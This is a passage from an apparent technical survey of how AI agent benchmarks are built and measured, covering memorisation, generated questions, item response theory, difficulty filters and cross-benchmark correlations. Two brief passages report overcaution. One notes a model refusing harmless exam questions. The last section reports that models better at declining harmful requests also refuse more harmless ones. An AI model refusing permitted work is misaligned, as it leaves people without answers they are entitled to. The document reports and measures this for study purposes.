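People can also write fresh questions. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the best models of the time showed little or no drop. The same year, researchers at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by turning GSM8K problems into templates and changing the names and numbers. Most models' scores fell, although the reasoning steps were the same. Both results suggested some models had partly memorised the older test. Those models are now obsolete, but *LiveBrowseComp*'s results suggest that recall still inflates scores on older research questions.

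Old and new questions can differ in difficulty as well as age. SynthWorlds, a 2025 benchmark, avoids much of this problem by using the same questions for two versions of the same world. One uses real names, while the other replaces them with invented ones and leaves the relationships unchanged. If the Sydney Opera House became "Calder Hall" and Jørn Utzon became "Ilan Vost", a model could no longer use facts about Utzon from its training data and would have to read the documents. The difference between a model's scores on the two versions shows how much the familiar names help.

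Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026), in *PhantomEnvironments*, tested four small models as search agents on 500 such pairs of questions. They then trained the models in other fictional worlds, where a program writes every article and question, and tested them again. The scores are F1:

| Model | Real names, before | Invented names, before | Real names, after | Invented names, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
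| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.7 | 9.9 | 34.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6 | 15.6 | 39.1 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.6 | 3.8 | 30.8 | 27.0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.3 | 10.3 | 26.7 | 18.3 |

Before training, every model scored 5 to 8 points higher with real names. Training in fictional worlds closes the gap only for the two Qwen models. Llama's gap shrinks by a point and Phi's grows slightly, although Kabra and colleagues write that the training closes the gap.

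The Qwen results help explain what the gap measures. Those models presumably still remember most of what they knew before training, but they have learned to search for the answer. The gap therefore reflects how much an agent relies on memory rather than how much it knows. It may also partly reflect the difficulty of searching for unfamiliar names.

In the same experiments, training only on templated questions raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on HotpotQA, whose questions people wrote, from 44.2 to 64.1, so the two kinds of question must require some of the same skills. But when templated questions described people by rare attributes, agents learned to paste the whole question into the search tool and find the right article in one step. They stopped breaking questions into parts and did worse on real questions.

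### Checking that each part of a question matters

*SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg et al., 2026) generates a simulated company instead of a set of articles. A program simulates the company's history day by day and updates its database and internal documents after each event. In one example, a coffee shop starts recording customers' milk choices on the third day and introduces free staff drinks on the tenth. Each gold answer comes from a database query and is later checked against a hidden log of every change.

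The harder questions combine several such complications. To confirm that each one matters, the program removes one part of the query at a time and checks whether the answer changes. Suppose the question is how many oat-milk drinks customers paid for, so the query requires oat milk and a price above zero. If the shop served 40 oat-milk drinks, 5 of them free to staff, the answer is 35. Without the price condition it would be 40, and without the milk condition it would be the number of all paid drinks, so both conditions matter. A question about total revenue from oat-milk drinks would fail this check, because free drinks add nothing to revenue and an agent that did not account for the staff rule would still be right.

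Unlike the deletion experiments on multi-hop questions, this check needs no model, so its result won't change as models gain knowledge. It shows that ignoring a rule gives the wrong answer, but not that an agent has to apply the rule itself. For about a third of the tasks with a single-number answer, an agent could copy the number from one of the company's reports.

The 256 tasks come from seven simulated companies. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 54.6% when it saw only the structure of the database, 71.2% when it also received one relevant document, and 86.6% when it could search on its own. The small open-weight model Gemma 4 26B rose from 33.3% to 54.6%. The tasks evidently require information from the documents, as intended.

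When Opus could open the company's files directly, it scored 88.8%, and more than half of its failures were only differences in format. Zhang and colleagues count those as correct, which raises the score to 94%, and treat this agreement as confirmation of the answer key. But one of their own examples shows that the agent and the key can agree and both be wrong. A question asks how many customers held Bronze loyalty status on 21 August, but the company reassigned customers' levels on 26 August and overwrote the old ones. The first version of the gold query used the current levels and returned 880, and Opus made the same mistake in all 12 of its runs. The hidden log exposed the error, and the corrected answer is 826. Without the log, the agreement would have seemed to confirm the wrong answer.

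Zhang and colleagues also compare their simulated bank with BIRD, a benchmark with human-written questions about a real Czech bank's data. They compare the benchmarks' features and how realistic their data is. For example, balances add up on 92% of account-days in the simulated bank and on all of them in the real one. The comparison doesn't include agents' scores on BIRD, so it can't show whether the two benchmarks would rank agents alike.

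### Controlling the size of the search

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoHoSearch*, argue that people have trouble writing very hard search questions because they can't see how many candidates each clue leaves open. Their program can, because it works from a graph of 7.6 million Wikipedia pages and the links between them. For a link from page A to page B, they define the *search space* as

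S(A → B) = {e : e has the same type as A, and e links to B}

If A is the Sydney Opera House and B is Jørn Utzon, the search space is every page about the same type of building that links to Utzon's page. A larger search space gives an agent more candidates to rule out.

About half of the 544 questions have a tree structure. The program picks an obscure answer with three links to other pages. Each link alone must leave more than three candidates, any two must leave more than one, and all three together must leave exactly one. This makes every clue necessary, at least within the graph, as in SynthCorp. Each linked page has further clues of its own. The other questions use up to ten pages linked to each other in several directions, so an agent can't solve the parts separately.

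A language model turns the links into deliberately vague descriptions. Search agents then look for alternative answers, and a filter removes questions that an agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2 answered correctly in several attempts. Human reviewers accepted 75.5% of the remaining questions unchanged and another 22.3% after small changes. They confirmed that the answer was unique for only 70.8%. For the rest, they found no alternative but couldn't rule one out, since a fact missing from the graph could make a second answer fit.

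GPT-5.5 scored 34.7% on the generated questions, and the next best of the 11 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 16.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 15.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 13.3%. The leading companies have since released stronger models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 10.0%, compared with 58.8% on the human-written BrowseComp, and its successful runs averaged 61 tool calls, compared with 35 on BrowseComp. Given 16 attempts per question, it found the gold answer at least once for 38.3% of the generated questions, so many of the questions it usually fails are solvable.

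The generated questions are clearly harder than BrowseComp's, but it is less clear how much of the difference comes from search-space size and structure. The difficulty filter also made the set harder, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may have affected DeepSeek's models differently from others. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 11.9% on the tree questions and 8.0% on the more tangled ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A better test would vary only the search-space threshold and skip the filter. Zhao and colleagues also show that BrowseComp's hidden entities are better known and leave fewer candidates, which explains why it is easier. However, people might be able to write harder questions if they had the same link counts.

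### Questions that people might actually ask

One LoHoSearch question asks for an album that includes singles from "Album A", which has a solo song by "Person D", a television host born in the late 1970s with one child. Nobody is likely to need that answer. MoNaCo is the strongest example of a benchmark with questions people might want answered. Wolfson and colleagues asked crowd workers to write questions that would interest a particular kind of person, such as a history professor or an amateur chef, and that would take a long time to answer. One of these questions is whether left-wing parties in Europe are more likely than right-wing ones to have a woman as leader. It is one short sentence, but answering it takes facts from 719 Wikipedia pages.

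The 1,315 questions need an average of 43.3 pages. The median is 12, so a minority of questions that need far more pages raises the average. HotpotQA's questions need 2 pages, and MuSiQue's need an average of 2.6.

No single worker could answer such questions reliably, so trained workers first broke each one into steps. For the question about party leaders, the steps would include listing the countries, listing each country's parties and finding each party's leader. Other workers answered the small questions, about 90,000 in all, and recorded where they found each answer. A program then did the counting and comparing. MoNaCo therefore combines human-written questions with gold answers partly computed by code. A comparison table with separate ticks for "human" and "programmatic" would obscure this combination.

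The annotated steps let researchers separate finding facts from combining them. GPT-4o had an F1 of 49 from memory and only about 59 when given all the evidence, so much of its difficulty was in combining the facts. The best of the 15 models, OpenAI's o3, reached 61.2 from memory alone, so natural questions evidently do little to stop models from relying on recall. The answers can also go out of date. Wolfson and colleagues expect the answers to half of MoNaCo's questions to change within a few years, and updating them would mean paying people to repeat much of the work. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Wolfson and colleagues tested no agents that search in several steps, the systems the benchmark suits best.

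To measure naturalness, Wolfson and colleagues showed 18 graduate students 900 questions from MoNaCo and eight other benchmarks without naming the sources. The students thought a machine had written 20% of MoNaCo's questions, compared with 7% for Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries. They rated MoNaCo much closer to the natural benchmarks than to HotpotQA, MuSiQue and two others that the researchers class as artificial. But people wrote HotpotQA's questions too, after a program had chosen the pairs of articles. Questions may seem artificial because their writers, human or machine, start from the documents and work back to a question.

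None of the nine benchmarks in that study has questions written by a current language model, so the study can't show whether people would find such questions unnatural. None of the comparisons of agents' scores matched human-written and generated questions for topic, amount of evidence and difficulty filtering. A direct test could give crowd workers and a language model the same personas and instructions, put both sets of questions through the same checks, and run the same agents on both. Without such a test, low scores on generated questions are good evidence that an agent struggles with those questions, but a poor basis for estimating how often it would fail on questions like MoNaCo's.

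## Statistical measurement of difficulty

Matching generated questions to human-written ones in difficulty requires a way to measure difficulty. A tick for "complexity calibration" doesn't show that a benchmark has such a measure, because designers could earn the tick with very different procedures. Some count structural features, as Lee and colleagues did when they added entities and properties. Others estimate difficulty from the responses of many models, and others run one strong model and discard the questions it solves.

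A count may predict failure poorly, as DRBENCHER's did. Estimating difficulty from models' responses measures it directly, but only for the kinds of model tested. A filter shows only that one model failed an item, which could be slightly hard, extremely hard or impossible, so it doesn't measure difficulty.

### Item response theory

*Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that comes from educational testing. The simplest, known as the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives each agent an ability θ and each item a difficulty b:

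P(correct) = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

An agent of ability 1 has a 73% chance of passing an item of difficulty 0, because σ(1 − 0) = 0.73. Its chance of passing an item of difficulty 3 is 12%, because σ(1 − 3) = 0.12. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Software fits the model by finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

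A simpler measure, the average failure rate, depends on which agents tried the item. Suppose only strong agents (θ = 2) attempted one task, only weak agents (θ = −1) attempted another, and half of the attempts at each succeeded. The failure rates are equal, but the difficulties are 2 and −1, and a strong agent would pass the easier task about 95% of the time. Uneven testing like this is common because running every agent on every task is expensive. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) used a table of results in which 49% of the cells were empty.

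Failure rates also understate differences in difficulty near 0% and 100%. For agents of equal ability, an item with a 59% failure rate is 0.36 units harder than one with a 50% rate, but an item with a 99% rate is 2.4 units harder than one with a 90% rate.

If every agent attempts every item equally often, the one-parameter model ranks items in the same order as their failure rates, and its only advantage is the scale. In *CWE-bench* (2026), for example, 11 agents each attempted 250 computer-security tasks four times. On the task of median difficulty, the model predicts success rates of 77% for the top group of agents, 61% for the middle group and 42% for the bottom group. These figures imply that on a task 2 units harder, the top group would succeed about 31% of the time and the bottom group about 9%. The gap between them shrinks from 35 points to 22, although the agents' abilities are unchanged.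 For 66 of the tasks, the estimated difficulty exceeds even the best agent's ability, so the model predicts that this agent will fail them more often than not.

A high difficulty estimate doesn't always mean that a task demands more skill. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) fits the same model to agents' results and warns that the estimates may also reflect whether a task is feasible, how strict its grader is and how familiar it is. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) notes that task-level results are not public for many major agent benchmarks, so outsiders often can't make such estimates.

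### How a benchmark weights difficulty

A benchmark score is an average over items, so it depends on the proportion of easy and hard items. Suppose two models both score 95% on easy items, but on hard items one scores 20% and the other 50%. If a tenth of the items are hard, the overall scores are 87.5% and 90.5%, a gap of 3 points. If half are hard, the scores are 57.5% and 72.5%, a gap of 15 points.

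Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, turn this observation into a theory. They estimate each item's difficulty with the one-parameter model and rescale it so that the easiest item is at 0 and the hardest at 1. If s(z) is a model's success rate on items of difficulty z, its score on n items is

S = (1/n) Σ s(zᵢ)

The score therefore weights each part of the difficulty scale by the number of items there. To see how far those weights are from the ones a user wants, Sun and colleagues calculate the average distance that items would have to move along the scale to match the desired spread. With no particular use in mind, they take an even spread as the target:

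mismatch = (1/n) Σ |z₍ᵢ₎ − uᵢ|, where uᵢ = (i − ½)/n

Here z₍ᵢ₎ is the difficulty of the i-th easiest item. Four items with difficulties 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1 would have to move to 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, so the mismatch, which is the average shift, is about 0.24.

The mismatch limits how far a benchmark can distort the gap between two models:

|observed gap − gap under the target| ≤ L × mismatch

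L is the fastest rate at which one model's lead over another changes along the scale. If the lead changes by at most 5 points over any tenth of the scale, L is 0.5. MATH-500 has a mismatch of 0.164, so with this L, the gap it shows between the two models could differ by up to 8.2 points (0.5 × 0.164 = 0.082) from the gap on an even spread. If the gap on the even spread is larger than 8.2 points, MATH-500 must rank the two models in the same order.

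This guarantee is of limited use because finding L requires measuring both agents along the whole scale. The theory also fits poorly with the one-parameter model behind the difficulty estimates. In that model, the agent with the higher ability has the better chance on every item, so changing the mix of difficulties can change the size of its lead but never reverse it. A reversal requires each agent to be better on some items, which a single ability score can't represent.

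A second measure, the largest gap G, is the longest stretch of the scale without an item. In the four-item example it is 0.8, between 0.2 and 1. Sun and colleagues consider a model that improves over an interval of width w and prove that a benchmark can reliably detect the improvement only if w is larger than G. At least one item must then lie inside the interval, so enough repeated runs will detect the change. Otherwise, the whole improvement could fall between two items, and no number of runs would reveal it.

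The proof concerns the worst case, in which a model improves only on problems inside the gap. Training that helps with problems of difficulty 0.5 would normally help somewhat at 0.4 and 0.6 too, so scores on items on either side of the gap would usually reflect some of the improvement.

### Results for 25 benchmarks

Sun and colleagues applied both measures to 25 benchmarks, four of which test agents. Ten had a mismatch of at least 0.10, and eight had a gap of at least 0.10. Only HumanEval was in both groups. The last column below, which is an extra calculation, gives the average largest gap if the same number of items were placed at random between the easiest and the hardest.

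| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch | Largest gap | Gap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.002 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.035 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.137 |
| GAIA | 165 | 0.084 | 0.051 | 0.035 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.036 | 0.113 | 0.099 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.053 | 0.149 | 0.091 |
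| USACO | 307 | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.021 |

The last four benchmarks test agents, and none has a large mismatch. GAIA is below both thresholds. CORE-Bench Hard, in which agents reproduce the results of published research, exceeds only the threshold for gaps. Its largest gap is about what chance would produce with 45 items, and such estimates are too uncertain (a standard deviation of 0.017 to 0.041) to be confident that the true gap is above 0.10. Sun and colleagues argue that a gap matters even when a benchmark's small size explains it. That is fair, but the remedy for CORE-Bench Hard is more tasks, whereas HumanEval's gap is nearly five times what chance would produce.

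### Adding items where they are missing

BENCHFILL, a program by the same team, writes new items to fill gaps in difficulty. It targets the midpoint of a gap and selects the four existing items closest to that difficulty. A language model rewrites each of them four times, using nearby items and their difficulties as a guide, and another model checks the answers. The models that supplied the original difficulty estimates then attempt each new item, and their results give its difficulty on the same scale. The best new items become material for the next round, for up to eight rounds, and at least three human experts check the final item.

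One original problem, with a difficulty of 0.864, is to find how many white rooks can share an 8 × 8 chessboard with 6 black ones if every rook attacks only rooks of the other colour. BENCHFILL changed the board to 9 × 9 and the number of black rooks to 7, which raised the difficulty to 0.886, against a target of 0.885.

On eight benchmarks, adding three items reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 33% on average. Placing every item exactly at a midpoint would have reduced it by 35%, and rewriting randomly chosen items reduced it by 18%. None of the eight benchmarks tests agents, whose tasks would be harder to rewrite because each also needs a working environment and grader.

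Sun and colleagues also tested whether filling a gap helps detect progress. They lightly trained three models to improve near a gap in AIME 2024, 2025 or 2026. On the original 30 questions, average scores rose by 0.1, 1.0 and 0.2 points, but none of these gains was statistically significant. With one BENCHFILL question added, scores rose by 2.4, 3.7 and 3.4 points, and all three gains were significant.

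Almost all of the extra gain comes from the added question. For the averages to rise that much, accuracy on that question must have increased by about 72, 84 and 100 points. The experiment confirms that a well-placed question can reveal a change that doesn't show up in the others. But the models may have improved only on problems like the added one, so the experiment doesn't show a general improvement at that level of difficulty.

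### One scale, twelve models and an even target

These results all assume that items fall on a single scale of difficulty. Sun and colleagues tried statistical models with two or three abilities, but most of the fits were unstable. This instability is a good reason to prefer the single-ability model for these data, but it isn't evidence that only one kind of ability exists. Results from 12 models may be too few to distinguish several kinds.

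For the 21 benchmarks that don't test agents, Sun and colleagues used 12 open-weight models with between 1.7 billion and 397 billion parameters, chosen to cover a wide range of ability. Leaving out any one model barely changed the difficulty estimates, with an average correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark. No single model therefore determines the scale, but the scale may not be right for models stronger than all 12. For the agent benchmarks, they used published results from proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with one attempt per task, and did not run this robustness check.

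Sun and colleagues justify the even target by proving that it is the safest choice when one doesn't know where on the scale two models differ. But whether a spread is even depends on how one measures difficulty. If an item's difficulty were its percentile within the benchmark, every benchmark would be perfectly even. One extremely hard item can also raise the mismatch, because the rescaling then pushes all the others towards 0. A company that knows what mix of work its agent will face should use that mix as the target, and Sun and colleagues agree that an uneven spread is not a flaw when it suits the purpose.

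Some evidence suggests that an even spread of difficulty helps when a benchmark's purpose is general. Sun and colleagues removed items from eight mathematics benchmarks to make the difficulty of each more even, then compared each benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing items at random gave 0.895. About 60% of the total improvement came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, and three of the eight didn't improve.

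### What a difficulty filter does

A filter that discards whatever a chosen model solves removes the easier items. This can be useful when a benchmark is close to saturation, but it can also make scores much less informative. Two agents with abilities of 0 and 1 would score about 38% and 62% on items with a difficulty of 0.5, but 1.8% and 4.7% on items with a difficulty of 4. With 300 items, the first gap is about six times its standard error and the second only twice, so a test that is too hard separates the agents far less reliably. The low, closely bunched scores on LoHoSearch may be an example of this effect.

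*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses the same idea in an economic model of benchmarks, in which an item is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of current leading models. As leading models improve, the informative items become harder and more expensive to write.

Filtering also ties a test to the models available when it was built. In May and June 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collected questions that are easy for people and kept only those that at least one of five leading models got wrong at least once in four attempts. In the results published that November, the five best models were correct on 96% to 98% of attempts.

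New models are only part of the explanation, because this filter was lenient. A question that all five models answer correctly 90% of the time still has an 88% chance of producing at least one error in 20 attempts. So many of the questions that passed the filter were probably ones the models usually got right.

A filter can also concentrate faulty items, as it did with ImageNet, and Kelly and colleagues' own audit is consistent with this. They grouped each question with its close variants into a "family". People had solved the original question in 251 families, but the audit still removed 115 of these (46%) for ambiguity, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. Without an audit of the questions the filter rejected, we can't tell how many of the faults were due to filtering.

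Statistical models can't easily identify broken items. If none of the tested models solves an item, the responses show only that it is beyond their ability, so a broken item looks the same as a very hard one. For this reason, Liu and colleagues left unsolved tasks out of their analysis of one cybersecurity benchmark.

### Easy questions and repeated attempts

Humanity's First Exam consists of 544 easy questions, with tasks such as counting mugs in a picture, following simple written rules and reading text in an image. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but not the task. Kelly and colleagues ran each of 18 models six times on every question, without tools.

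From those six runs, they calculate the chance that four attempts would all be correct. If a model was right in c of the six, the chance is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from c. A model that was right five times out of six has a single-attempt accuracy of 83%, but its chance of four correct answers is only 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying this figure across the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 attempts are correct.

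| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

Astra leads Opus by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points when all 16 must be correct. (Opus refused to answer a few harmless questions, which cost it 4.4 points on the strictest measure.)

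The fall from the ceiling to the last column, which Kelly and colleagues describe as a gap in reliability, combines two kinds of failure. Astra's results hardly change when it repeats a question (second and third columns), and its lower family score comes almost entirely from particular variants that it gets wrong every time. Luna often gets the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. Averaged over the models, each kind of failure accounts for about half of the shortfall. Repeating a question and taking the most common answer could help Luna but would do little for Astra.

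The exam's results also cast doubt on a single scale of difficulty. At high reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score was 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions and 69.9% on visual ones. At low effort, the scores were 55.1% and 66.8%, so which questions were harder for the model depended on the reasoning effort.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models had answered incorrectly, so Astra's score of 92.4% doesn't mean that it fails 7.6% of everyday tasks. They also didn't measure how consistent people are. People solved the original questions 90.8% of the time in a single attempt without tools, which is below the leading models' single-attempt scores.

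### Adaptive testing

Instead of giving every model the same items, a tester can choose items to suit each one. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, did this with a two-parameter model, in which each item also has a *discrimination* a, which measures how sharply success rises with ability:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

An item's *Fisher information*, a²P(1 − P), measures how much the item helps in estimating a model's ability, where P is the model's probability of solving it and a is how sharply the item discriminates between ability levels. With a = 1, an item that the model has a 50% chance of solving provides 0.25 units, and one with a 2% chance provides about 0.02, so about 13 of the harder items are needed to match one of the easier items. Adaptive testing starts with a rough estimate of ability, gives the model the most informative item, updates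 the estimate and repeats.

Hofmann and colleagues fitted item parameters to results from 102 language models on six benchmarks, then used training checkpoints of six other models to test adaptive item selection. They measured validity by how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability. Adaptive selection helps most when few items are used. With 10 items per benchmark, the average error was 20.0 places for random items scored by accuracy, 14.1 for random items scored by estimated ability and 10.1 for the adaptive method. With 500 items, the errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3.

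The adaptive method reduces noise even with larger budgets. On a measure of how much scores jump between successive versions of a model, it scored 4.9 with 500 items, compared with 10.2 for random items scored by accuracy. Scoring random items by ability gave 10.9, so the improvement came from the choice of items.

The adaptive method also avoids many faulty items, because success on them is often unrelated to ability, which gives them low discrimination. Random sets of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 known labelling errors, compared with 0.01 for adaptive sets. Both figures are probably too low, because the audit that identified the errors covered only part of MMLU.

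These experiments used models with 2.8 billion to 65 billion parameters and mostly short questions. The method could save more money on agent tasks, which cost far more to run, but it first needs results from many agents on every task. It also becomes less useful as models improve. Items that none of the original models solved all receive the same maximum difficulty, so a much stronger model soon reaches items whose difficulty the method can't distinguish. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting the parameters regularly.

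Item response theory can also help decide which items to publish. Kelly and colleagues used a two-parameter model to choose 28 of their 136 families for release and kept the rest private. Models' scores on the public families had a rank correlation of 0.97 with their scores on the full set.

### Signal and noise

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach and evaluates the benchmark as a whole. It defines *signal* as the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, and *noise* as the standard deviation of one model's scores over the last few checkpoints of its training run. It divides both by the average score, so that benchmarks with different scoring scales are comparable, and then divides signal by noise.

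One study examined when tests of small models are a good guide to decisions about large ones. It used models trained on 25 collections of text and checked, for each pair of collections, whether the small and large models ranked them in the same order. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted the share of matching pairs well, but the ratio of signal to noise did, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks.

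A smaller test was sometimes better. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios gave a higher ratio than using all 57 and raised the share of matching pairs by 2.6 percentage points. Heineman and colleagues suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of wrong answer labels, because 10 of the 20 subjects with the most label errors were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. This evidence is weak, since about seven subjects would be in both groups by chance.

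Replacing right-or-wrong scoring with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer also raised the ratio, from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Small models almost never solve such problems, but they can still assign the correct solution a higher or lower probability. This measure is useful during training, but it is hard to apply to an agent that can complete a task in many ways.

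For agents, noise could instead be the variation between repeated runs. If a group of agents scores between 40% and 80% on a benchmark, and one agent's repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the ratio of the score range to the noise is about 27. If a difficulty filter narrows the scores to between 8% and 12%, and the standard deviation is 1 point, the ratio is 4. A high ratio still doesn't show that a benchmark measures the right ability, because agents that have memorized different amounts of the answer key could also produce one.

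### Human working time as a scale

The difficulty units of item response theory have no everyday meaning, so some researchers use the time that a skilled person needs for a task. The best-known example comes from METR, a research nonprofit that reports each model's *50% time horizon*, which is the length of the software tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR's method assumes that

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

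where t is the human working time, α reflects the model's ability and β is the cost of each doubling of the task's length.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily on this scale, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Extending a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their statistical model also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

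The human times are rough. METR usually had about four people attempt each task and averaged the times of those who succeeded, which leaves out anyone who worked for hours and failed. For 29% of the tasks, the time is an expert's estimate because METR had no usable measurements.

Liu and colleagues instead estimated difficulty from models' responses to 170 METR tasks and then compared it with human time. The logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. Assuming a discrimination of 1, a model that completes one-hour tasks half of the time would complete ten-hour tasks about 6% of the time. The fit is close partly because the tasks range widely, from single computer operations to research engineering. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch suggests that human time would be a much poorer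 guide to difficulty on a benchmark of only 5- to 20-minute tasks.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains why the decline in success on longer tasks doesn't establish how the risk of failure builds up within a task. Some analysts have concluded from the decline that this risk falls as a task proceeds, but the same pattern can appear when the risk within each task is constant. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure for each hour of work and the other half a 10% risk. Success is 70% on one-hour tasks and 53% on two-hour tasks, so the second hour seems to carry a risk of only 24%, compared with 30% for the first. The risk seems to fall because the riskier tasks make up a smaller share of the successes as length increases.

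Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how hard it is for models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on long computer tasks and estimates how long each would take a person. Of the tasks that were hard by that measure, 76.3% were also hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of the easy ones. Agents still failed short, routine tasks if they required quick reactions to the screen or careful visual checking. Kelly and colleagues found that human and model accuracy were negatively correlated across 19 types of question, with a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well on counting objects, where models struggled. Because the researchers had selected questions that models failed, the correlation may not hold for ordinary questions.

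An item's visible features don't predict its difficulty well either. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, familiar answers were easier for both people and models, but most other features had little connection with accuracy. *Messier* (2026) found only a modest relationship between an agent task's written description and its difficulty relative to other tasks in the same benchmark. A designer who wants items of known difficulty will usually have to run a range of agents on them, and do so again as agents improve.

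## Correlations between scores on different benchmarks

A benchmark's items can cover a good range of difficulty and still test the wrong ability. One way to check is to compare its scores with scores on other benchmarks. If a benchmark measures search skill, models that do well on it should also do well on other search benchmarks (*convergent validity*). Its scores should correlate less strongly with scores on benchmarks for other abilities, such as arithmetic (*discriminant validity*). Psychologists have used both checks since the 1950s.

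Suppose 50 models take two search benchmarks and two arithmetic benchmarks. These are the rank correlations between their results:

| | Search A | Search B | Arithmetic A | Arithmetic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search A | 1 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Search B | | 1 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Arithmetic A | | | 1 | 0.86 |

Scores on benchmarks with the same label correlate at 0.86, so the labels pass the first check. They fail the second because scores on search and arithmetic benchmarks correlate almost as strongly, at 0.84 on average. A buyer could predict a model's rank in arithmetic from a search benchmark nearly as well as from another arithmetic benchmark. The labels would pass both checks if the four correlations between search and arithmetic were about 0.4.

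How low those correlations should be depends on how the abilities are related. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers should predict the pattern before they look at the scores. For example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with social intelligence. The requirement that two abilities not correlate is very hard to meet for language models, because almost all their abilities improve together.

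### Fifty-six benchmarks

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied both checks to 56 benchmarks, using scores from 53 models. Seventeen of the benchmarks test capabilities and 39 test safety. Each question needs only one response, so none tests agents. The models range from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters and include proprietary ones such as o1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

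The team took a phrase describing what each benchmark measures from its paper, then sorted the benchmarks under 11 labels. For benchmarks from HELM, an earlier evaluation project, they used HELM's category where there was one. The labels are broad, with "Reasoning" covering school mathematics, law-school admission questions and matching database records.

They left out four saturated benchmarks and four on which scores depended heavily on response format. One of the latter was bAbI, a set of short reasoning puzzles. Models were instructed to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions had a two-word gold answer, such as "west north". Forty-seven models scored zero on all 52.

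Scores on capability benchmarks with the same label correlated fairly well, but no better than scores on benchmarks with different labels. Excluding summarisation, which was distinct from the rest, the difference between the two average correlations was zero to two decimal places. Like the labels in the invented table, "reasoning" and "knowledge" therefore don't indicate which benchmarks' scores correlate more strongly.

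Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those with the same label had an average correlation 0.29 lower than capability benchmarks did, and many pairs labelled "bias" or "refusal" had correlations near or below zero. Desai and colleagues don't treat this as proof of bad design, because a word like "bias" can cover several unrelated behaviours. Noise also lowers agreement, according to a standard formula:

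observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two benchmarks' reliabilities, meaning how strongly each one's results correlate with a repeat of the same test. If the true correlation is 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the observed correlation is only 0.57.

The correlations supported one pair of safety labels well. Refusal benchmarks reward models for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks reward them for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Scores on the two had an average correlation of −0.42, so models that are better at declining harmful requests also tend to decline more harmless ones, which the refusal score alone doesn't show.

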